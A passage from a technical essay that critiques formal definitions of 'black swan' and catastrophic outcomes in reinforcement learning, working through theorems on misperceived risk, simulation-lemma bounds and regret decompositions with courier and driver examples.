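The proof also limits how slow this convergence can be. Measured as an average per step, the estimate after $t$ steps is off by more than $\eta$ with a probability of at most

$$4\,e^{-t\eta^2/(2c^2)}$$

Here $c$ is at least as large as the perceived size of the largest loss. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, the driver at the ford perceives that loss as about 56,500. The formula therefore guarantees an average within 100 of the perceived one, with 95% confidence, only after at least 2.8 million steps. Actual convergence may be much faster. The proof also treats the rewards along a trajectory as independent draws, which they usually are not in an MDP.

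Under certain conditions, the second part of the theorem gives a lower bound on the error that remains:

$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(s)-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s)\big|=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\big((R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,\epsilon_{\min}-R_{bs}\,\epsilon\big)(R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,C}{R_{\max}^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some positive constant times". $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible loss, $R_{bs}$ is the loss above which the high-risk condition holds, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any S-black swan. The constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ come from the definition.

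The bound is positive only if $(R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,\epsilon_{\min}$ is greater than $R_{bs}\,\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon_{\min}$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the largest loss must be more than twice $R_{bs}$. With Tversky and Kahneman's function and $C$ at 1,000, $R_{bs}$ is about 5,170, so the largest loss must exceed about 10,340. The loss from the river does. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 0.76 per step, but leaving out the river changes the driver's average by about 90.

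The subtraction in the formula is unnecessary. The theorem assumes that the agent sees every loss at least as optimistically as an agent with safe perception would. Errors about small and large losses then have the same sign, so the proof should add them, but it subtracts one from the other.

A more serious problem comes at the end of the proof, which divides the total error into a part due to $u$ and a part due to $w$ and has to show that they cannot cancel. The proof states, without deriving it, that the part due to $w$ is at most a constant between 0 and 1 times the bound. If the constant is 1, the bound falls to zero.

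The two parts can cancel. Suppose a policy brings a loss of 100 on 99.9% of steps and a loss of 29,574 on the remaining 0.1%. The true average loss is 129.47. An agent with Tversky and Kahneman's loss function perceives each loss of 100 as 129.47, and if its $w^-$ is flat up to 0.001, it gives the large loss no weight. Its perceived average is also 129.47. With $C$ at 1,000 and $\epsilon$ at 0.002, the large loss is an S-black swan and the bound is positive, but the difference between the true and perceived values is zero.

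The proof avoids this example only because it changes the meaning of $V_{\mathcal{M}}$ from the true value, as in the theorem, to the value under a safe perception, which may itself distort rewards and probabilities. The true rewards cannot serve as the safe perception under the theorem's assumption, because $u^-$ makes small losses feel worse than they are. Lee and colleagues point out that safe perceptions are not unique, so the size of the gap depends on which one is used for comparison.

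It is still plausible that an agent whose perception never improves will usually keep misjudging a policy's value, but the theorem assumes this lack of improvement. The function $u$ distorts every reward and $h$ distorts every state before the agent records them. Neither function changes with experience, so the agent misjudges the same disaster in the same way however many times it meets it.

This assumption suits an instrument that cannot record values above a certain level, or a log that drivers fill in only if they get home. It is much less convincing for a bank, which can compare the losses in its accounts with the losses it expected. The theorem therefore cannot show that experience fails to correct misperception.

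The result concerns only a policy's value, although Lee and colleagues describe it in the talk as a lower bound on approximating the true optimal policy. An error in value need not change which policy the agent chooses. If the danger were on the road before the fork, the driver would overvalue both roads by the same amount and still choose correctly between them.

An agent can also choose the wrong policy while valuing that policy correctly. Suppose the agent with the average loss of 129.47 could avoid the large loss by accepting an extra loss of 10 at every step. Its true loss would fall to 110 per step, but it would perceive the loss as about 141 and refuse. If it gave the large loss its proper probability, it would perceive the loss under its current policy as about 149 and would switch.

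### How long until an encounter

Theorem 5 is meant to say how many steps an agent takes before it is likely to have met an S-black swan. Lee and colleagues want to use the answer to decide how often people should correct their perception. According to the theorem, the agent has met an S-black swan with a probability of at least $\delta$ if the number of steps satisfies

$$t\ge\frac{\log(\delta/p_{\min})}{\log(1-p_{\max})}+1$$

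The probabilities $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are meant to be lower and upper limits on the chance of an encounter at each step. In the theorem, however, they have the same formula:

$$p_{\min}=p_{\max}=\frac{R_{\max}-R_{bs}}{2R_{\max}}\,\epsilon$$

The proof uses $\epsilon_{\min}$ instead of $\epsilon$ for the lower limit, but the true probability of encountering an S-black swan can still fall outside the limits. If there is one S-black swan with a probability of 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.0015, the upper limit is below 0.00075, which is less than the true probability. The formula multiplies a share of the range of possible rewards by the probability of a single reward, and the result needn't equal the probability of an encounter.

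Suppose, though, that the chance of an encounter is known to be $p$ at every step. The formula still gives the wrong answer. The logarithm in the denominator is negative, so whenever $\delta$ is large enough compared with $p$, the required number of steps is negative too. For $p=0.001$, the theorem's formula and the correct one give these results:

| Chance of an encounter | Steps by the theorem's formula | Steps actually needed |
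|---|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 694 | 1 |
| 50% | −6,210 | 693 |
| 95% | −6,852 | 2,995 |

Taken literally, the theorem promises a 95% chance of an encounter after a single step, when the real chance is 0.1%.

The proof makes two mistakes. It starts from the probability that the first encounter happens at exactly step $t$, which is $(1-p)^{t-1}p$. This falls as $t$ grows and never exceeds $p$, so waiting longer cannot raise it to 50%. The proof then divides an inequality by $\log(1-p_{\max})$, a negative number, without reversing the inequality.

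The relevant quantity is the probability of at least one encounter by step $t$. The agent avoids an encounter for $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the condition is

$$1-(1-p)^t\ge\delta$$

Rearranging gives $(1-p)^t\le 1-\delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the negative number $\ln(1-p)$, this time reversing the inequality, gives

$$t\ge\frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A driver who takes the ford every evening therefore has an even chance of an accident within 693 evenings, or about 1.9 years. The chance reaches 95% after 2,995 evenings, a little over eight years. No finite number of evenings makes an accident certain, although the theorem allows $\delta=1$.

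The corrected formula requires the chance of an encounter to be the same at every step, whatever has happened before. If the chance varies but never falls below $p$ before the first encounter, the number of steps the formula gives is still sufficient. Here $p$ is the risk on each crossing, not the discounted visitation probability that Lee and colleagues use. In the river example, the visitation probability is about 0.0009, and using it would put the 50% mark at about 770 evenings instead of 693.

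The theorem also assumes that, under the optimal policy, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Even the best plan can then reach every state that represents a disaster. In the ford example, the optimal policy never leads to the river, so for a driver who misjudges the ford, we have to calculate the time to an accident under the plan he believes is best, using the true probabilities.

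A 50% or 95% chance of disaster is far too high a threshold for deciding how often to check perception. To keep the chance of an accident before the next check below 1%, the driver would have to check at least every ten crossings. He can work this out only if he knows the risk or an upper limit on it. If he believes the risk is zero, then by the formula he never needs to check.

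## What separates a black swan from ordinary suboptimality

A plan's regret is an average, so it does not show whether the plan loses a little every time or a great deal on rare occasions. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find that theoretical work on misspecified objectives likewise typically does not distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely suboptimal ones. Their definition starts from baseline value, the expected value if nobody deploys an agent. When a planner has a wrong model, the distinction also depends on what the planner believed.

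### Two routes

A courier can take either of two routes. The slow one pays 0.8 a trip. The fast one pays 1, but one trip in 10,000 also involves a crash that costs 5,000. Crashes cost 0.5 a trip on average, so the fast route is really worth 0.5. The courier's model contains no crashes, so she values the fast route at 1 and takes it, with a regret of 0.3 a trip.

Each trip can be modeled as a two-step MDP. In the first step, the courier picks a route and collects the pay for it. In the second, she either arrives, with a reward of 0, or crashes, with a reward of −5,000. Any reward below −500 counts as catastrophic.

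Now suppose crashes never happen on the fast route, but it has a toll of 0.5 that is missing from the courier's map. The route's true value is still 0.5 and her regret is still 0.3, but the worst outcome is paying the toll.

Or suppose a crash loses her only 1,000. The fast route's true expected value is then 0.9, which makes it the better choice, so her regret is zero. She still crashes once in 10,000 trips and is just as unprepared for it.

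Finally, suppose a careless courier has a correct model. She values the fast route at 0.5 and takes it anyway. Her regret is 0.3, and she crashes as often as the original courier. But hers is not a good-faith plan, because her own model ranks the slow route higher.

| Case | Regret per trip | Catastrophic state reached? | Good-faith plan? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Toll instead of crash | 0.3 | No | Yes |
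| Crash costing 1,000 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Careless courier, correct model | 0.3 | Yes | No |

Each of the other cases differs from the original in only one column, so knowing any two of regret, severity and good faith does not determine the third.

Severity matters if the courier learns from experience. A courier who meets the toll can correct her map after one trip and switch to the slow route, so her total regret is 0.3. A courier who risks a crash makes 10,000 trips on average before her first crash, so her total regret by then averages 3,000. Until it happens, her results seem to confirm her model, since every trip earns 0.2 more than the slow route would have. For a courier who never changes her plan, severity adds nothing if the rewards measure everything she cares about, because losing 0.3 a trip is equally bad whether the cause is tolls or crashes.

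### Jin and Lee's definition

Lee and colleagues define a black swan as a state-action pair and leave the policy open. Two of them have since published a definition for policies. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should become safer through exposure to shocks, and they define a black swan event by the quantity

$$\Delta(t)=V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi^{*})-V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi^{\dagger}_t)$$

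The policy $\pi^{*}$ is optimal in the true model, and $\pi^{\dagger}_t$ is optimal in the agent's perceived model at time $t$. Jin and Lee use the term "robustness gap" for $\Delta(t)$, the regret from following $\pi^{\dagger}_t$ instead of $\pi^{*}$. A black swan event occurs when this gap is large, which they write as $\Delta(t)\gg 0$ without giving a threshold.

The formula ensures good faith, because $\pi^{\dagger}_t$ is by definition optimal in the perceived model. The gap is zero for the careless courier because her perceived model is the true one, and its best policy is the slow route. Severity appears only in the explanation after the formula, where Jin and Lee add that the agent visits states with very low rewards that it perceives as far less severe. By the formula alone, the toll is as much a black swan as the crash, and the crash costing 1,000 is not a black swan.

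The formula also describes a lasting exposure to harm rather than an event. The gap is 0.3 on every trip the original courier makes with her faulty model, whether or not she crashes.

In a footnote, Jin and Lee describe black swans as catastrophic events to which a system assigns "near-zero probability or insufficient negative cost". The "or" improves on the definition by Lee and colleagues because it includes the nuclear operators, whom their definition leaves out.

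Jin and Lee's theorems do not establish their conclusion that black swans are inevitable in complex environments. According to one theorem, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a perceived model whose best policy is catastrophically suboptimal. This cannot hold in every such environment, since no policy is worse than another when all rewards are equal. Where it does hold, it shows only that a bad model exists, not that the agent will have it. For the courier, one can construct a model with the right crash rate as easily as one without crashes.

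Their lower bound on the gap is more useful. It follows from an identity that holds for any pair of models:

$$\Delta=\big[V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi^{\dagger})-V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi^{\dagger})\big]-\big[V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi^{\dagger})-V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi^{*})\big]-\big[V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi^{*})-V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi^{*})\big]$$

In words, regret is the amount by which the agent overvalues its chosen plan, minus that plan's perceived lead over the truly best plan, minus the amount by which the agent overvalues the best plan. For the original courier this is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0, or 0.3. Jin and Lee replace the three brackets with limits $c^{\dagger}$, $\delta^{\dagger}$ and $\epsilon^{*}$, and get

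$$\Delta\ge c^{\dagger}-(\delta^{\dagger}+\epsilon^{*})$$

With the courier's numbers as the limits, the bound is exactly 0.3.

The identity also shows why overvaluing a plan need not cause regret. When a crash costs 1,000, the courier overvalues the fast route by 0.1. But that route is also the best plan, so the same 0.1 appears in the last bracket and the regret is zero.

### Adding severity to the definition

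One way to add severity is to set a minimum for the policy's expected value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does this by treating performance below a safety threshold as catastrophic. In the courier example, this fails to separate the crash from the toll, the two cases that most need separating, because the fast route has an expected value of 0.5 in both, so they fall on the same side of any threshold.

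The alternative to a severity threshold on the true reward is to mark individual outcomes as catastrophic. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) does so with a safety label on each state-action pair, separate from the reward. *Trial without Error* (2017) stipulated which outcomes in Atari games were catastrophes. In Pong, it was a catastrophe if the paddle went close to the bottom of the screen, which is not a bad outcome in the normal game. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still cause catastrophes. A threshold is less flexible than a separate label, but it needs no second set of judgements.

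The Atari experiments also give a reason to tie the definition to a policy. An agent can avoid some catastrophes by changing course just before they happen, and the researchers call these locally avoidable. Others result from a much earlier error. In Pong, for example, an agent can lose a point that it could have prevented only hundreds of frames earlier. The courier's crash is of this second kind, because she makes no decision after choosing the route.

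No source cited here combines a good-faith plan, a catastrophic state and a misjudgement of that state in one formal definition. The definition below assembles one from Jin and Lee's perceived model, the "or" in their footnote and a severity threshold. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the visitation probability of a pair under policy $\pi$ in the true model, and $d^{\dagger,\pi}(s,a)$ the same quantity in the perceived model. The policy carries a black swan at $(s,a)$ if

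$$\text{1. (good faith)}\quad V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}V_{\mathcal{M}^{\dagger}}(\pi')-\eta$$

$$\text{2. (severity)}\quad R(s,a)<-K\quad\text{and}\quad d^{\pi}(s,a)>0$$

$$\text{3. (misjudgement)}\quad d^{\dagger,\pi}(s,a)\le\kappa\,d^{\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{or}\quad R^{\dagger}(s,a)\ge-K$$

The tolerance $\eta$ sets how close to optimal the plan must look, $-K$ is the severity threshold, and $\kappa$ is a small fraction such as 0.01.

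The original courier meets all the conditions with $K=500$ and $\eta=0$. So does the courier whose crash costs 1,000, although her regret is zero. The toll example fails condition 2, and the careless courier fails conditions 1 and 3.

Each condition excludes cases that the others allow. Suppose a courier knows about the crash and its loss of 1,000, but takes the fast route because it is still worth 0.9. She is taking a calculated risk and fails only condition 3. Another courier believes that roadworks reduce the fast route's payoff to 0.7 and knows nothing of crashes, but takes the route out of habit. She fails only condition 1.

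Condition 3 compares the perceived probability with the true one instead of using a fixed limit. If any probability below one in 1,000 counted as negligible, the courier who takes a calculated risk would wrongly meet the condition, even though their estimate of one in 10,000 is accurate. The tolerance $\eta$ must be below 0.3, or even the careless courier's plan would count as good faith.

Because of the cutoff for rewards, the definition covers disasters that the planner did not recognise as disasters but excludes those it recognised and underestimated. Suppose a courier estimates the chance of a crash correctly but expects the damage to be 600 when it is 5,000. She takes the wrong route, but her case fails condition 3 because she does see a crash as catastrophic.

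The definition covers all three drivers at the ford, whether they misjudge how likely an accident is, how bad it would be, or both. It no longer covers them once roadworks send them over the bridge. It sets no upper limit on the true probability, so a frequent disaster qualifies if the agent thinks it impossible. Anyone who wants "black swan" to imply rarity can add the limit $\epsilon$ from the earlier definition.

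### Regret depends on the alternatives

The definition leaves regret out, partly because regret depends on which other policies are available. The older concept of a blind spot illustrates this. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained in a simulator that omits some real-world features. One example is a driving simulator without ambulances. An agent trained there can't tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one, so it keeps driving instead of pulling over.

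Several real states can correspond to one simulated state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the simulated state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of those real states. In their experiments, an action was acceptable if its value was within a margin $\delta$ of the best action's value in that state.

Suppose all crashes on the fast route happen on black ice, which covers the road on one morning in 10,000 and is missing from the courier's model. On such a morning, the fast route brings −4,999 and the slow route 0.8. This difference is large enough to make the courier's starting point a blind spot for any reasonable $\delta$. The same is true if the loss from a crash is 1,000, because the difference is still 999.8.

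If crashes are random and equally likely every morning, a crash cost of 1,000 makes the fast route always the best action, so there is no blind spot. With a crash cost of 5,000, the shortfall is only 0.3, the same as for the toll.

The zero regret in the third row of the table depends on the assumption that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Someone who could see the ice would take the fast route on clear mornings and the slow one on icy mornings, and would earn 0.99998 a trip. The courier's regret relative to that policy is about 0.1, even though the crash, its probability and the resulting loss are the same as before.

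### How a tiny error in probability becomes expensive

The courier's model is right about 9,999 trips in 10,000, yet it doubles the value of the fast route. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large such an effect can be. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

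$$\big|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\big|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The left side is the difference between the values of the same policy in two models. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in any reward. $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in any set of transition probabilities, measured as the sum of absolute differences. Moving a probability of 0.0001 from one state to another gives an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.0002, because one state loses 0.0001 and the other gains 0.0001.

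The first term is a reward error repeated over the effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The second contains the horizon twice because the model may put a share $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong state at each step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.99, no reward errors and an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.0002, the limit is 0.99, or about 1% of the highest possible value of 100. If the model misplaces a tenth of the probability, the limit rises to 990, which is useless because no two values can differ by more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace new probability at every step even after it has misplaced all there is. They track the share on which the models still agree, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, and obtain

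$$\big|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

This gives a limit of 90.8 instead of 990. For the small error it gives 0.98, almost the same as before. There is a pair of models that differ by exactly this amount, so no better limit is possible from the same information.

Both limits assume rewards between 0 and 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper on models that rank two policies in the wrong order, notes that if rewards lie between $a$ and $b$ instead, every difference in value is multiplied by $b-a$. A catastrophic state affects the calculation through this factor. The courier's rewards run from −5,000 to 1, so the factor is 5,001.

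Because a trip has only two steps, a version of the lemma for a fixed number of steps fits it better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a paper on when an agent can trust its model, derive this limit for $H$ steps without discounting:

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le H\epsilon_r+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}R_b\,\epsilon_p$$

$J$ and $\hat J$ are the true and perceived values of a policy, $\epsilon_r$ is the largest reward error, and $\epsilon_p$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces. Rewards must lie between 0 and $R_b$. Adding 5,000 to each of the courier's rewards puts them in this range without changing any comparison, because every trip has the same number of steps. With $H=2$, $R_b=5{,}001$ and $\epsilon_p=0.0001$, the limit is 0.5001, and her actual error is 0.5.

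This limit is useless if she gets the probability right but believes that a crash costs nothing. The largest reward error is then 5,000, and the formula allows a difference of 10,000. Zhu and colleagues also give an exact expression that weights each error by how often the policy meets it. For the courier, it always adds up to 0.5:

| What the courier believes about a crash | Error from probability | Error from reward |
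|---|---:|---:|
| Impossible, would cost 5,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Impossible, would cost 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Correct probability, costs nothing | 0 | 0.5 |

All three beliefs give the fast route the same value and lead to the same choice, which is another argument for the "or" in condition 3.

Errors in value also limit regret. Lobel and Parr show that if a plan is optimal in the perceived model, its regret is at most the error in its own value plus the error in the value of the truly best plan. For the courier, this limit is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and the actual regret is 0.3. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to plans that are only nearly optimal in the perceived model by adding the plan's shortfall in that model to the limit.

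These are upper limits, and a model can be badly wrong without causing any loss. Zhu and colleagues point out that two models can predict completely different next states and still give every policy the same value, when those states are equally good. The loss depends on the error in probability multiplied by how much the states differ in value.

The worse a possible disaster is, the smaller the error in a model that can make a bad plan look optimal, and the more data it takes to detect that error. The courier believes the fast route is better by 0.2, so if a crash means a loss of 5,000, the route is the wrong choice when the probability of a crash exceeds 0.2/5,000, or one in 25,000. To rule out a higher probability with 95% confidence, she would need about 75,000 trips without a crash. If the loss were 5 million, the critical probability would be one in 25 million, and she would need about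 75 million trips.

### Agent deficiency and model effect

Once a plan has failed, it is natural to ask whether the fault lay with the planner or with the model. Zhu and colleagues answer with a counterfactual. They keep the planning procedure fixed, replace its model with the true one, and ask what plan it would have produced. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the procedure produces from the perceived model, $\pi^{\circ}$ the policy it would produce from the true model, and $J^{*}$ the highest achievable true value. Regret then splits into two parts:

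$$R=J^{*}-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\big[J^{*}-J(\pi^{\circ})\big]}_{A}+\underbrace{\big[J(\pi^{\circ})-J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{W}$$

The agent deficiency $A$ is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model. The model effect $W$ is the change in value from replacing the model.

With the true model, the original courier would take the slow route and earn 0.8, so her $A$ is 0 and her $W$ is 0.3. Both values are the same in the toll case. The careless courier already has the true model, so her $W$ is 0 and her $A$ is 0.3. In the case of the crash with a loss of 1,000, the model is also wrong, but correcting it would not change the route, so $A$ and $W$ are both 0.

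$A$ cannot be negative, but $W$ can, because a wrong model sometimes helps a poor planner. Suppose a routing program drops every risk below one in 1,000 before it compares routes. Given the true model, it ignores the crash, which loses 5,000, and picks the fast route, so $A$ is 0.3. If its model instead includes imaginary roadworks that reduce the fast route's reward to 0.7, it picks the slow route. $W$ is then −0.3, and the regret is zero because the two faults cancel.

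The split depends on where the analyst draws the line between model and procedure. If the same program receives the true probabilities and drops the small ones while planning, the regret of 0.3 is agent deficiency. If it drops them while building its model, the same regret is a model effect, even though the trips and crashes are identical.

Lee and colleagues place the distortion of probabilities in the agent's perceived model, but they take it from cumulative prospect theory, which describes people who know the stated odds. Someone who knows that the risk is one in 10,000 and gives it no weight arguably has a correct model and a faulty decision rule. On that reading, the plan was not optimal under the person's own model, so the resulting disaster is not a black swan.

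A planner can also have zero agent deficiency without acting in good faith. Zhu and colleagues describe a choice between three actions whose true rewards are 0, 0 and $c$. The perceived model is correct except that it assigns the first action a tiny positive reward. An odd planning procedure takes the second action if the first appears to have a positive reward, and otherwise takes the third. With the perceived model, it takes the second action, which it expects to yield nothing, although the model predicts $c$ for the third. With the true model, it takes the third action and gets $c$. $A$ is therefore 0 and $W$ is $c$, so the decomposition attributes the whole loss to a nearly perfect model, although the planner did not choose the action that the model ranked best.

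### What observed episodes cannot separate

Splitting the regret into $A$ and $W$ requires knowing what would have happened with a different model. According to Theorem 1 in *Dual-Frontier*, an observer cannot learn this by watching the planner, even if they know the perceived model and the planning procedure. The proof constructs a family of worlds that look the same from outside but divide the regret differently.

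Three roads lead from a starting point to either a good destination, with reward 1, or a bad one, with reward 0. (The paper allows the good destination's reward to be any positive number up to the reward limit.) Road 0 always leads to the bad destination. Road 1 leads to the good one with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer doesn't know. Road 2 always leads to the good one.

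In the perceived model, all three roads lead to the bad destination. The planning procedure compares only Roads 0 and 1, which tie in this model, and it breaks ties by taking Road 0. The planner therefore gets a reward of 0. Road 2 would have given a reward of 1, so the regret is 1 for every value of $\lambda$.

Given the true model, the procedure would take Road 1 and earn $1-\lambda$ on average. (If $\lambda$ is 1, the roads tie again and it earns 0, which fits the same formula.) It follows that

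$$A=\lambda,\qquad W=1-\lambda$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, Road 1 always works, and a correct model would have removed the entire loss. If $\lambda$ is 1, only Road 2 works, and a correct model would have made no difference because the procedure never considers Road 2.

In every world, the observer sees the planner take Road 0, reach the bad destination and earn nothing. Any estimate $x$ of $A$ must therefore have the same distribution in every world. Its error is $|x|$ if $\lambda$ is 0 and $|x-1|$ if $\lambda$ is 1. These errors add up to at least 1, so the average error is at least one half in at least one of the two worlds. Always guessing one half achieves this bound, and further episodes cannot improve on it. An observer who has to say which of the two extreme worlds is real can do no better than chance.

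Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to planners that estimate values from a limited number of simulated runs. Every simulated run in the perceived model yields zero reward, so even a complete record of the planner's simulations is the same in all the worlds.

The perceived model in the proof is exactly right about Road 0, the only road the planner ever takes, so comparing its predictions with results would reveal no error. The courier's error is easier to detect because her model is wrong about the route she uses, and a crash exposes the mistake. But no number of trips on the fast route would reveal the slow route's reward. If that reward were 0.4 instead of 0.8, she would have no regret. Someone reading her log therefore does not know even the total regret, which the observer in the proof does know.

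### Establishing good faith after a failure

The theorem is compatible with knowing that a planner acted in good faith. All three roads tie in the perceived model, so taking Road 0 is a good-faith plan for every value of $\lambda$. The agent deficiency, however, ranges from 0 to the full regret. A planner can therefore act in good faith and still be so limited that a correct model would not have helped it.

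An investigator who has the perceived model can check good faith directly by comparing the perceived value of the plan the planner followed with the highest value that any policy has in that model. This requires no knowledge of the true model, but it does require the perceived model as it stood before the failure. If the planner is a program, its operators can save a copy.

Without such a copy, we can't tell the original courier from the careless one, because both take the fast route every time and crash once in 10,000 trips. Yet one has an $A$ of 0 and a $W$ of 0.3, and the other has the reverse. Asking them what they believed is a poor substitute, because both have a reason to say they knew of no danger, and people tend to misremember what they expected once they know what happened.

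The investigator can also intervene by telling the couriers the true odds and cost of a crash. The original courier should then switch to the slow route, while the careless one should carry on as before. This test replaces the model, as in the definition of $\pi^{\circ}$, and is valid only if nothing else changes. If the agent is a program, the investigator can restore the old version and change only the model. But a person who has just crashed may have become more cautious in general, and then the careless courier would switch too.

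Zhu and colleagues calculate how many trials such an intervention needs. If the investigator runs the deployed policy and $\pi^{\circ}$ for $m$ episodes each, along with a reference policy that is close to optimal, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimate of $W$ is at most

$$2HR_b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The formula for $m$ also includes the size of the largest reward, and $m$ grows with its square. Estimating the courier's $W$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 96 billion trips under each policy by this formula. The number is so high because the formula allows for results spread across the whole range of rewards. A standard estimate based on how much the courier's results vary gives about a million trips on the fast route, including roughly a hundred crashes. If nobody is willing to repeat the disaster, the investigator has to calculate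 the values from a trusted model of the environment or run the trials in a simulator. The verdict on the planner then depends on the accuracy of that second model.

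## Catastrophe measured against deploying no agent

In the courier example, any reward below −500 counted as catastrophic, but nothing in the example justifies that threshold over −50 or −4,000. Marklund and colleagues avoid choosing such a threshold by comparing an agent's performance with two reference values: the value of the outcome if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a world in which nothing matches human wishes.

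### The best case and the worst case as yardsticks

In one hypothetical case, a player has spent years building a city in the computer game Minecraft. The designer of an AI helper values the city's future at 100 if the player carries on alone, 120 with the best possible helper, and 0 if the helper razes the city. The designer also has a phobia of spiders and would put the value at −1,000 if the helper turned every building into a giant spider. The city and the phobia come from Marklund and colleagues, but the numbers are only illustrative.

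Most theoretical work measures regret, which is how far the value falls short of the optimum, 120. A helper that raises the value to 110 has a regret of 10, and one that lowers it to 90 has a regret of 30. Regret alone doesn't show that the first helper is better than no helper and the second is worse.

Some researchers divide regret by the distance between the best and the worst case. Razing the city then scores 120/1,120, or about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems minor only because a city of spiders would be so much worse. Marklund and colleagues object that the worst case corresponds to a malicious agent, one that knows what people want and pursues the opposite. The usual worry about AI is that an agent with some other goal does harm as a side effect. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than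 deliberate torture.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophe by the worst case. An agent's goal is catastrophic if, as the agent becomes more powerful, pursuing that goal drives expected human value down to that of the worst state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. If both trains go straight on, the result is worth 0.9. If one train turns and loses time, the result is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train turns. If both turn, they collide, which is worth 0. An agent that wrongly values the collision at 1 has a catastrophic goal.

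If a mechanical lock prevents both trains from turning, the worst remaining state is a delay worth 0.4, and an agent that aims for this delay meets the same definition. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophe, in which expected human value ends up at or below a level $\eta$. That level can be anywhere from the worst value up to just below the best, so the analyst must again choose a threshold.

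### Baseline value

Marklund and colleagues use "contemporary state" to mean the state of the environment when the agent becomes available. Performance, $V$, is the expected discounted reward from then on, measured by the designer's true preferences. The expectation is over chance events, the different agents the design process might produce, and the designer's own uncertainty.

Part of that uncertainty is about the designer's own preferences. Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer could write these preferences as a computer program if given enough time. Until then, the designer doesn't know which program that is, so the true reward function $r^*$ is a random quantity.

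The first reference value is the baseline value, the expected return if nobody deploys the agent:

$$V^{\emptyset}=\mathbb{E}\big[r^*_{\gamma}(H^{\emptyset})\big]$$

$H^{\emptyset}$ is the sequence of states without the agent, and $r^*_{\gamma}$ adds up the discounted true rewards along it. The world still changes without the agent. In the Minecraft example, the player keeps building, so the baseline is the value of the city's whole future rather than of the city as it stands.

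Earlier researchers also used inaction as a baseline, and some penalised an agent for changing the environment more than inaction would have. Marklund and colleagues use the baseline to separate beneficial from harmful performance, rather than to constrain the agent.

The baseline of deploying no agent can't be the threshold for catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase and does nothing useful to make up for it performs below that baseline, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. Measuring how catastrophic an outcome is requires a second reference value in addition to the baseline.

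### A trajectory unrelated to human preferences

The way the world would go without the agent contains a good deal of information about what people want. People have already built houses and roads in useful places, and they will go on improving things. The world also meets some human needs, such as the need for oxygen, because humans evolved on Earth.

The second reference value belongs to a course of events that contains no such information. Marklund and colleagues call it the orthogonal value:

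$$V^{\perp}=\mathbb{E}\big[r^*_{\gamma}(H^{\perp})\big]$$

$H^{\perp}$ is a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of $r^*$ and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one described by the shortest computer program.

Independence alone would not be enough, because any fixed sequence of states is independent of everything, even one that shows a splendid city almost any designer would like. The simplicity condition excludes the city sequence, since a program that describes such a city has to be long.

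### The degree of catastrophe

For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

Here $\eta$ is a fraction, whereas Cross and colleagues use the same letter for a value. If performance lies between the two reference values, the largest $\eta$ that satisfies the inequality is

$$\frac{V^{\emptyset}-V}{V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp}}$$

The degree is the share of the benefit that the agent undoes. Suppose the city's baseline value is 100 and its orthogonal value is 0. A helper that breaks a vase worth 0.1 has a degree of 0.001, one that brings the value down to 50 has a degree of 0.5, and one that razes the city has a degree of 1. The maximum degree is 1, so the city of spiders scores no higher than bare ground.

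The degree does not depend on the unit of reward. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies all three values by 100, so the ratio stays the same. The high-risk condition of Lee and colleagues does depend on the unit, as the loss of \$10,000 showed.

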